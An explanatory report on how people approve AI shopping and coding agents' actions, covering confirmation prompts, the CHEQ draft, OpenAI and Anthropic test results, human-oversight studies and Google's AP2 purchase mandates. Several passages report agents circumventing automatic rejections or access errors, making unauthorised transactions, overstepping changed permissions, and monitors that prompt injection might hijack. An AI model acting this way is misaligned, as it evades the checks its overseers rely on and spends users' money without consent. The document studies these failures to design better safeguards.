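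Approval gates suit tools with a single clear purpose. A tool called "pay" always pays, so the code can stop for approval every time the agent calls it. A browser agent may request only a left click at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, and that request doesn't show whether the click will open a photograph or buy a bicycle. In one of OpenAI's examples, the code allows only clicks on a particular button, which works because OpenAI built the page. On a shop's website that the developer has never seen, code can't easily identify the button that places the order, so the agent has to rely on the model to recognise it.

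Fowler's egg purchase is an example of this gap. His card details were already in his Instacart account, so Operator could pay with one more click on the web page. A gate on a payment tool would not have stopped the purchase, because Operator didn't use a payment tool. A developer could close the gap by keeping saved cards out of the agent's browser. The agent would then have to request the card through a gated tool, and the shop couldn't charge the user until someone approved.

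### A signed description of the action

Shops could also require the confirmation themselves, whatever software the user's agent runs on. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It is an internet draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft dates from July 2025 and was due to expire on 25 January 2026 unless renewed.

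Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a traveller who discusses business class and coach at length with a travel agent's AI, then says "go ahead and book it". The AI books business class, which the traveller can't afford. A confirmation prompt written by the same model might not help, since the model would treat its misreading as correct. The researchers therefore want the confirmation to run outside the language model.

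1. The user asks the agent to book a flight, and the agent sends a booking request to the airline's server.
2. The server recognises that the request comes from an AI agent and checks its policy. The user or the airline may have set a rule that any flight over $100 needs confirmation.
3. The server holds the booking and replies with three web addresses. The user's app needs one to open the confirmation page and passes on another, which points to the booking. The agent keeps the third, where it will later find the result.
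4. The user's browser opens a confirmation server, which may belong to the airline or to a separate company that the user trusts, and the user logs in.
5. The confirmation server fetches a description of the booking from the airline. It lists the flight number, date and price, and the airline has signed it digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
6. The user accepts or rejects the booking. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the signed description to the airline.
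7. The airline completes the booking, and the agent collects the result.

The agent never writes the text that the user approves. If it has chosen business class, for example, the confirmation page takes the price and other details from the airline's own record of the request. The airline also keeps evidence that the user agreed, which would help in a dispute over the charge.

The same arrangement can keep information from the agent. For a bank transfer, the agent would only ask the bank to start the process, without giving an account number or an amount. The user would enter both on the bank's own page, and the agent would learn only that the transfer had gone through.

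Rosenberg and colleagues had not settled the format of the signatures in their draft. The server also has to detect that a request comes from an agent, and they suggest several clues, such as the type of account that sent it. An agent that clicks through a website as a person would is harder to identify unless it declares itself. ChatGPT agent does this by adding a digital signature to every request it sends to a website, according to the AI Agent Index.

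The seller's cooperation matters more than any of these details. An airline could run such a server, but a person selling a used bicycle through a chat app could not, unless the marketplace ran one for them. The signature shows only who wrote the description and that nobody has changed it since. If the seller describes a cracked frame as in excellent condition, the signature will still be valid and the user will confirm a false description.

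### OpenAI's settings and scores in 2026

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single set of confirmation rules into its computer-use models. It trained GPT-5.4, released that March, to follow written rules supplied with each task instead. OpenAI provides a policy for high-risk actions that applies across its platform, and developers can add their own. OpenAI said it made the change so that it could correct the rules quickly, without retraining the model, and so that developers could adapt them to their products.

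OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says developers can write custom confirmation policies to suit different risk tolerances. A shopping company might require a prompt before each message to a seller, or allow small purchases without one where OpenAI's own policy permits it. OpenAI said the new method would also let users make the rules stricter for themselves, but that it was not launching that feature at the time.

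OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of the company's written confirmation policy, which users get by default. OpenAI ran its models with and without the policy in realistic workplace software for email, web browsing, sales and similar tasks. It made the tasks deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar items, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted unintended harmful outcomes, including transactions the user had not authorised.

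| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented around four in five of the unauthorised transactions by the three older models. Those models relied on it heavily, so loosening its wording could be risky. GPT-6 Astra was far more careful than the older models without the policy, so it gained less from it. The policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which stood at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

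The 2025 tests measured how often an agent asked when it should, while the 2026 test counted bad outcomes in situations that OpenAI had designed to produce them. Astra's 4.3% for unauthorised transactions therefore does not mean that it asks less reliably than ChatGPT agent did in 2025. Even so, the perfect 2025 scores on payments don't carry over to harder conditions. When the instructions were ambiguous and several items looked alike, Astra, one of OpenAI's most careful models, still made some unauthorised transactions.

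OpenAI has also begun to let a second model answer some requests for approval. In Codex, its coding agent, a feature called Auto-review examines actions that would take the agent outside the area where it may work freely. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions from its own use, 720 would have interrupted the user. The second model approved 713 of these and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user is interrupted far less often, but the safety of the other 717 actions now depends on a model's judgement.

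A refusal works only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested how its models responded just after Auto-review rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a related test, where the obstacle was a warning or access error in the software the agent was using, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Because the tests used automatic refusals, they do not measure how often an agent would work around a user's refusal.

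Most of these tests involve a single task. At the end of September OpenAI released "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that stay on all the time, handle recurring chores and follow up by text message and email. Such an agent could spend weeks watching for bicycles, and the user's wishes and permissions may change in that time. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and tested how well they kept track of such changes. When the user's permission changed openly in the middle of a task, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases.

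They did worse when they had to work out what each new task allowed. In that test, a dot received a first task, then a series of related ones, then a last one. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of the runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. None of the oversteps was severe, but an agent that has spent a month on other errands might still act on the $400 limit after the user has decided to spend less without telling it.

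OpenAI also adapted Auto-review for dots and tested it on invented cases in which the agent did something the user had not allowed, including spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval. The reviewing model did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, as is true of many shopping instructions. For example, "Get me that bike if the price is reasonable" could mean that the agent may buy it at $390 or that it should come back with an offer.

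## Whether the person approving can catch a mistake

Even when an agent asks for approval, the person answering has to notice what is wrong. If the mistakes that get through are on average no worse than the ones people stop, then

share of harm avoided = confirmation recall × share of shown mistakes that the person catches.

At Operator's recall of 92%, if users caught half of the mistakes they were shown, about 7 of the 13 errors that its model made in 100 requests would go uncaught. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI counted the errors on one set of tasks and measured recall on another. Some of the errors may also have come at steps that needed no approval.

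OpenAI gave no figure for how often users spot a mistake. Other researchers have since measured it, mostly with programmers, whose agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

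A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, although plans are also easier to disagree with because most jobs can be done in several reasonable ways.

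Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had approved everything in advance, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. One such prompt asks permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A shopping agent that asks "Submit this form?" also tells the user too little about what they are approving.

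*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They apparently stepped in when something looked wrong instead of answering each approval request, which works only while they are watching.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as people gained experience reviewing software changes proposed by AI agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments. Their approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient across the board. Better agents would explain some of the rise in approvals, but the fall in comments also fits fatigue.

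### Experiments with planted mistakes

Usage data can't show how many bad actions people approve, because nobody knows which actions were bad. Experimenters solve this by planting them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

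The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise a low figure, because it announced in the same article that automatic screening will replace most prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who sat through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

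*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what an approval prompt should contain. Eighty volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

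Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
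| The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts added about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which made their job easier, because they had more reason to look closely than a real user whose agent is nearly always right. That may be part of why Anthropic's testers did so much worse.

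People who miss a mistake often feel sure that they haven't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

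Skill at the underlying task helped. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By the same logic, someone who knows bicycles is better able to notice that a frame is too small than someone who has often bought things through an agent.

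A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The studies closest to shopping are the smallest. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, one of which was to put a particular pizza in an online cart. The pizza task went wrong in one of nine attempts, when the agent's log listed three items added but the cart held two, and the participant believed the log. Comparing the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets went wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

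For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had taken reasonable steps.

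People who watch an agent live can also miss mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate shoppers. Supervision helped, largely because participants stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them said they switched between the agent's written plan and the moving browser, and often missed actions as a result. They were also frustrated that Operator asked before placing an order but not before choosing among several valid options. A final approval prompt may not show the options the agent rejected.

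The agent's own account of its work can also mislead the person. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), few of the 303 participants noticed when an agent under an outsider's control was deceiving them.

Putting the measured rates into the formula, with Operator's recall and its 13 errors, gives a wide range.

| Source of the catch rate | Shown mistakes caught | Harm avoided at 92% recall | Errors left out of 13 |
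|---|---|---|---|
| Rate that OpenAI's 90% estimate requires | 98% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, facts arranged by consequence | 76% | 70% | 3.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 41% | 7.6 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 12.5% | 11.4 |

None of these people was spending their own money. A user who set a limit of $400 would probably notice a request for $450 more reliably than a programmer notices one bad command among 50. A listing for a 52-centimetre frame when the user needs 56 is easier to overlook, and the price doesn't reveal the mistake.

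### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions by risk. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project because programmers can restore earlier versions. Only the remaining actions, such as shell commands and anything outside the project, are checked. Operator's instructions likewise let it fill a cart without asking.

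If only high-risk requests need approval, nobody checks the low-risk ones for mistakes. This matters less if people were catching few of those mistakes anyway. Suppose an agent would make 60 requests, ten of them serious. If Anthropic's pattern holds, no longer asking about the 50 minor ones could raise the chance of catching a serious mistake from about 5% to about 17%, while giving up a chance of about 5% of catching each minor one. The requests have to be sorted correctly, though. For example, a free trial that turns into a paid subscription looks minor on the day the agent signs up.

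Better timing can help as well. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for timing checks, based on how long a check takes and how long it takes to redo work when a mistake is found late. In their experiment with 48 people, tasks with checks timed by the model took 13.5% less time than tasks with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. For the bicycle, the agent might ask the user to check its chosen listing before it spends two days bargaining over the wrong size, though this adds another interruption.

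Another remedy is to have a second model screen the agent's actions, as OpenAI does with Auto-review. Shavit and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Anthropic made it Claude Code's default for individual and team plans in August 2026. In the study with 1,053 testers, the screening model blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that testers saw, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the model let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

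Shavit and colleagues warned that planted instructions that can hijack an agent might also hijack its monitor. Anthropic addresses this by showing the screening model only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The model doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker would plant instructions, or the agent's explanations, since a persuasive excuse could affect its decision.

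Anthropic tested the screening model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history. A shopping agent's monitor could make the same mistake by treating "find me a bicycle under $400" as permission to buy one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A second model also adds cost, and Shavit and colleagues noted that keeping records for it to check can threaten the user's privacy.

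Prompts can also make clearer what approving will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A prompt for the bicycle could cover the first two: "You asked for a 56 cm road bicycle for at most $400. This one is 52 cm and costs $300. The seller does not accept returns."

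Hossain and colleagues drew such statements from a record kept by separate software instead of from the agent's description. Payment companies do something similar when they use ordinary code, not a language model, to fill in the screen on which a user signs. In the experiment, people took about twice as long with the richer screens as with a short description, and they turned down slightly more legitimate requests. The volunteers saw only correct summaries. A wrong summary could be worse than none, because it would give people a reason to stop checking. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce the summaries, it detected 107 of 120 violations.

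Shavit and colleagues raised the possibility of a minimum review time, which would keep the "approve" button inactive for, say, 30 seconds. The evidence for it is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took longer when they caught a defect, but that doesn't show that making people wait makes them careful. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants read the screen arranged around consequences faster than the log and did at least as well with it. If a prompt leaves out the frame size, a timer would only give the user longer to look at the price. The delay is short for a single payment, but over 30 counteroffers it adds up to 15 minutes.

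During a cancellation period, the software holds an approved action for a while so the user has another chance to notice a mistake, possibly from another source, and cancel. Geoffrey Fowler learned of Operator's $31 egg purchase from his credit card app within minutes. If the software had held the order for an hour, he could have stopped it. But the seller has to wait too, and a private seller with another buyer waiting may refuse. A delay also doesn't help a user who never sees the alert.

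### Criticism of the human in the loop

Before shopping agents existed, legal scholars were already questioning rules that put a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. They call the usual error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see something that an algorithm does badly and add a human to make up for it, as though the combination would have the strengths of both.

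If a rule requires a person to approve every payment, a company can comply with a prompt through which people catch one mistake in seven. A rule for the whole system might instead limit how many mistaken payments get through and let the company decide how much to rely on a person, a second model or a spending cap. Regulators would then need to measure those mistakes, which is harder than checking that an approval button exists.

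In *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025), Passi argued that effective human oversight of agents is not currently feasible. One reason is what he calls the goal-plan-execution gap. The user states a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and carries out the plan, and things can go wrong at each step. His other reasons are that people struggle to observe what an agent is doing, and that whether a decision was right depends on its context.

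*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to set out what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system. They must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in while there is still time. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to step in, but often little else. In the bicycle example, the user would also have to know that agents sometimes misread frame sizes, see the listing itself, and be able to change the search. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people relax.

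Critics object that a company can use the approval to blame a user who had no means to judge a bad purchase. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related argument about UK and EU law, which it says focuses on certain arrangements of person and machine that may not achieve what lawmakers want. It calls for the law to assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the person do, so that people don't become scapegoats for failures outside their control.

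Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the problem grows with use, since people who hand over a task lose the skills they need to check it. They want developers to deliberately add friction, and employers to train supervisors, rotate them and preserve their skills. The measures for employers suit a company with staff, but a person buying a bicycle for themselves has nobody to rotate with.

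One reply is that critics who focus on the approval prompt overlook the other ways people oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it and review the results. A shopper can do much of this by setting a low budget and naming the frame size at the start. However, some of the developers' shortcuts were weak, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The same assumption hid the defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

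Besides catching mistakes and assigning liability, approval can preserve human dignity, as Shavit and colleagues note, citing Crootof and colleagues. Users may also want to make the choice themselves, as the people who supervised Operator did. A second model can check a purchase against the user's instructions, but that won't show whether the user will like the colour.

Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) also criticises human-in-the-loop rules. Passi et al. want better conditions for human oversight, while Lobel questions the impulse to require a person at all, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Anthropic's comparison supports Lobel's view for dangerous computer commands, but it doesn't settle the question for purchases, where the right answer depends on what the particular user wants.

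Even weak review can be worthwhile when a mistake is expensive. If an agent picks the wrong item one time in 20 and the user catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, asking for approval saves about $2 on average on a $300 bicycle that can't be returned. If the shop takes the bicycle back for $12 in postage, asking saves about 8 cents. On a $9,000 used car with no right of return, it saves about $61, and more if the size of the payment makes the user read more carefully.

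## Purchase limits signed in advance: the Agent Payments Protocol

A user who doesn't want to approve every purchase can set limits beforehand and let the agent buy within them. The hard part is convincing the seller that the user agreed to those limits. When an agent tells a shop that its user has agreed to spend up to $400 on a bicycle, the shop can't know whether the user did agree, the agent misunderstood, or a thief is using the user's account.

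Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules meant to solve this problem. The user digitally signs a record of the limits, called a "mandate", and the shop and the payment companies check each purchase against it before any money moves. Anyone can verify the signature with the signer's public key, a code the signer gives out freely.

### The September 2025 version

Google published version 0.1 in September 2025. At that point AP2 had three kinds of mandate.

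A Cart Mandate recorded a purchase that the user approved on the spot. The merchant listed the exact items, price, delivery address and any refund conditions, and signed the list as a promise to fulfil the order. The user then signed it, usually with a key stored in their device's hardware.

An Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the user was away. It could contain product categories or specific items, acceptable payment methods, conditions such as refundability, and an expiry time. It also contained a "prompt playback", the agent's plain-language restatement of the user's request.

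A Payment Mandate went to the card network and the bank that issued the card, so they knew that an AI agent had taken part and whether the user had been present.

Google gave the example of a user who wants two tickets for a concert in Las Vegas as soon as they go on sale, as close to the main stage as possible, for at most $1,000. The user signs an Intent Mandate and leaves. The merchant finds that three kinds of seat fit the request. It can call the user back to choose one and sign a Cart Mandate, or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. Google left that choice to merchants and expected them to weigh the sales lost by asking against the returns and complaints caused by not asking.

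Software can compare a price with $1,000, but it can't clearly test whether seats are "as close as possible". A merchant that sold the cheapest qualifying seats might stay within the budget but ignore that part of the instruction. In the next version, Google replaced the signed sentence with limits that ordinary code can check.

### Roles and mandates in version 0.2

Version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026, has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate approves one exact purchase.

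| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | The shops and products the agent may choose from | One checkout that the merchant has drawn up and signed |
| Payment Mandate, for the payment companies | How much the agent may spend, whom it may pay and from which account | One amount, to one payee, for that checkout |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

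- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the cart and writes the proposed mandates.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves them.
- The merchant draws up the checkout and checks the Checkout Mandate.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods. It checks the Payment Mandate and then releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card details that is valid only for this purchase.
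- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant after checking that the token belongs to this checkout.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, credential provider and processor may use one to communicate, but they must run their checks in ordinary code. Only the shopping agent is expected to be a language model.

The shopping agent writes the mandate, so the mandate could specify a 52 cm bicycle frame when the user needs 56 cm. A trusted surface that works properly will show 52 cm, because ordinary code displays what the user is about to sign, but the user still has to notice the mistake.

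One company can play several or all of these roles. The trusted surface can be a part of the shopping app that runs without a language model, or it can be a separate wallet, a bank's app, a phone's operating system or a browser. One company could therefore supply the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, leaving the merchant's side as the only independent check.

Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign the limits. The user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, and merchants trust the issuer to make sure that nobody can use the credential without the user's consent. The company signs with its own key once the user has agreed, and merchants rely on the company's word that the user saw and accepted the limits. Version 0.2 requires the company to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

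### Buying with the user present

Suppose the $300 bicycle is in an online shop that supports AP2, and the user is at the screen.

1. The agent puts the bicycle in the cart. The shop draws up a checkout with the item and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent picks one of the user's payment methods from the credential provider's list and writes both closed mandates. Each includes the same hash of the shop's checkout. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different code.
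3. The trusted surface shows the user the contents. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the signed mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies the signature and issues a payment token. It may involve the card network at this point.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop computes the hash of its latest checkout and compares it with the one in the mandate.
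6. The processor checks that the Payment Mandate refers to the same checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the shop raises the price to $340 after the user has signed, the hashes in step 5 no longer match and the purchase fails.

Google concedes that an ordinary web checkout could often replace this procedure, because the user is approving one exact purchase. AP2 mainly adds signed evidence. The protocol makes more difference when the user is away.

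### Buying with the user absent

The agent again writes the mandates, but this time they are open. The user reads and approves the limits on the trusted surface, then leaves. The open Payment Mandate contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the two together. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent that stole them could not use them.

When the agent later finds something that fits, the merchant signs a checkout for it. The agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which verifies the signatures and compares the payment with the user's limits before releasing a token. The agent then sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant compares the hash with its own checkout, as before, and checks that the user allowed the items and the shop. Finally,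 the processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout and to the open Checkout Mandate that authorizes it.

No single company needs to see all the details. If the user has listed three acceptable shops, the agent reveals only the relevant name, and hashes hide the other two. The merchant checks what the agent is buying, and the credential provider checks how much it is paying.

If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error. The agent then has to bring the user back to approve the exact purchase. A merchant can also require this approval if the request doesn't name a specific product. If the purchase clearly breaks a limit, the refusal is final. If the merchant doesn't accept mandates, the agent can use an ordinary checkout instead.

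In OpenAI's products, the agent or its software decides when to interrupt the user. Under AP2, the merchant can also decide, even though it has an interest in completing the sale. If a request is unclear, the merchant has some reason to bring the user back, since a disappointed customer may return the goods, but AP2 doesn't require this when the purchase meets every signed limit.

### The ten limits

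Version 0.2 defines two limits for open Checkout Mandates and eight for open Payment Mandates.

| Limit | What the user can fix | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | The shops where the agent may buy | Merchant |
| Line items | The acceptable products and the quantity of each | Merchant |
| Payees | Who may receive the money | Credential provider |
| Payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use | Credential provider |
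| Payment initiators | Which outside companies may start a payment for the user | Credential provider |
| Amount range | The most, and optionally the least, that one payment may be | Credential provider |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times | Credential provider |
| Budget | The total for all repeated payments | Credential provider |
| Linked checkout | That the payment is for a purchase under one particular Checkout Mandate | Processor, using a hash from the merchant |
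| Execution date | The earliest and latest dates for the payment | Credential provider |

If a card network is involved, it also checks the payment limits. A mandate can have an expiry time, and Google recommends making it as short as the task allows.

The line-items limit is strict. In one of Google's examples, the user wants one pair of red or blue shoes and one pair of socks. Red shoes with socks pass the check. Red shoes alone fail, and so do red and blue shoes together. The agent also can't buy the shoes today and the socks tomorrow, because Google has not yet worked out how to allow this without risking duplicate orders.

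A recurrence limit and a total budget can apply to the same purchases. Suppose a user lets an agent order groceries once a week, up to 12 times, for at most $120 an order and $1,000 in total. Twelve orders at $120 would come to $1,440, but after eight the agent has spent $960 and has only $40 left. Applying the budget requires a running total, which is easier to keep for a wallet that handles every payment than for a shop that sees only the payments made to it.

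Users don't have to set all of these limits. If a mandate has an amount range of up to $400 but no line items, the agent could buy a television instead of the bicycle.

Listing the product is difficult for a used bicycle, though. The line-items limit identifies products by codes like those shops give their stock, and a private seller's bicycle has no such code for the user to list in advance. No standard limit covers frame size, worn brakes, a delivery date or a right of return, although the 2025 Intent Mandate could include refundability. Developers can define new limits, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. This rule is safe because nobody can get round a limit by ignoring it, but it makes a limit on frame size useful only in shops that have adopted it. Elsewhere, the user is interrupted, which the mandate was meant to avoid.

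### A pair of sneakers for at most $200

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a complete example in which a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers.

The open Checkout Mandate allows one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" from one shop, Demo Merchant. The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop, and only for a purchase under that Checkout Mandate. Both expire one hour after they are created. The sample signature names an agent provider's key, so in this case the company behind the agent vouches for the user's consent.

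Thirteen seconds later the agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for $199, charged to a card ending in 4242. Six seconds after that it signs the closed Checkout Mandate. The shop's signed checkout lists one pair in women's size 9, standard shipping and 30-day returns.

| Limit | What the user allowed | What the agent bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and quantity | One pair, by product code | One pair with the same code | Pass |
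| Merchant and payee | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| Amount | Up to $200 | $199 | Pass |
| Linked checkout | The hash of the open Checkout Mandate | The same hash | Pass |
| Expiry | 3,600 seconds | 19 seconds | Pass |

The user receives no prompt when the agent buys. The purchase would fail the checks if the same sneakers cost $201, came from another shop, or were bought 61 minutes after the user approved the limits.

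But no limit mentions returns, so the purchase would also have passed if the shop had not accepted returns. The open mandate also gives the shoe's size only in the product code, not in the title, "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If a trusted surface displayed the title without the code, a user who needs a size 8 could sign for a size 9 with no way to notice.

The $200 ceiling appears in the mandate as 20000 because the amount range is in cents. But the documentation's short examples give 100.50 as the ceiling of an amount range and 1000.00 as a budget, and both appear to be in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would set the ceiling a hundred times too high.

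### Limits as a cap on losses

AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" at present, whereas many developers try to stop these attacks by training models to recognise planted instructions. The designers treat every language model involved, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker, and rely on the purchase limits to keep the damage small.

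If an attacker takes over an agent after the user has signed, the most it can spend in one payment is the top of the amount range. For repeated payments, the largest possible loss is

min(*B*, *n* × *M*),

where *B* is the budget, *n* is the number of payments allowed and *M* is the most that each can be. For the groceries above, that is the smaller of $1,000 and $1,440. An attacker might not even get that much, since a mandate that names the shops and products leaves a thief with nowhere to send the money. In the sneaker example, the worst that a hijacked agent could do is overpay slightly for the right shoes. With a mandate that has no limit except $400, it could lose the whole $400.

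The cap holds only if the agent can't use the same open mandate twice. Two $199 purchases under the sneaker mandate would cost $398. To prevent this, the ordinary code inside the shopping agent must not approve another checkout until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. Credential providers, networks and processors may also reject duplicates, but they don't have to. One design that Google suggests puts the agent's signing key behind ordinary code, out of the language model's control. This protects users if the model is hijacked, but not if the company writes the code carelessly.

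Users can also have several mandates active at once, and the caps add up. Mandates for a $400 bicycle, $200 sneakers and $1,000 of groceries expose the user to a loss of up to $1,600. Google recommends that shopping agents let users see and manage their active mandates, and notify them about purchases. Short expiry times also help, but a search for a used bicycle may take three weeks. A user who wants the agent to keep looking that long has to choose between a long-lived mandate and repeated requests to sign a new one.

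### What the signatures prove in a dispute

When a user disputes a charge, the mandates and receipts show what each side agreed to. In 2025 Google listed six kinds of dispute and the main evidence AP2 would supply in each. The last column of the table below adds what that evidence would not settle.

| Dispute | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user bought something and falsely claims fraud | The mandate the user signed | Whether someone else was holding the user's device |
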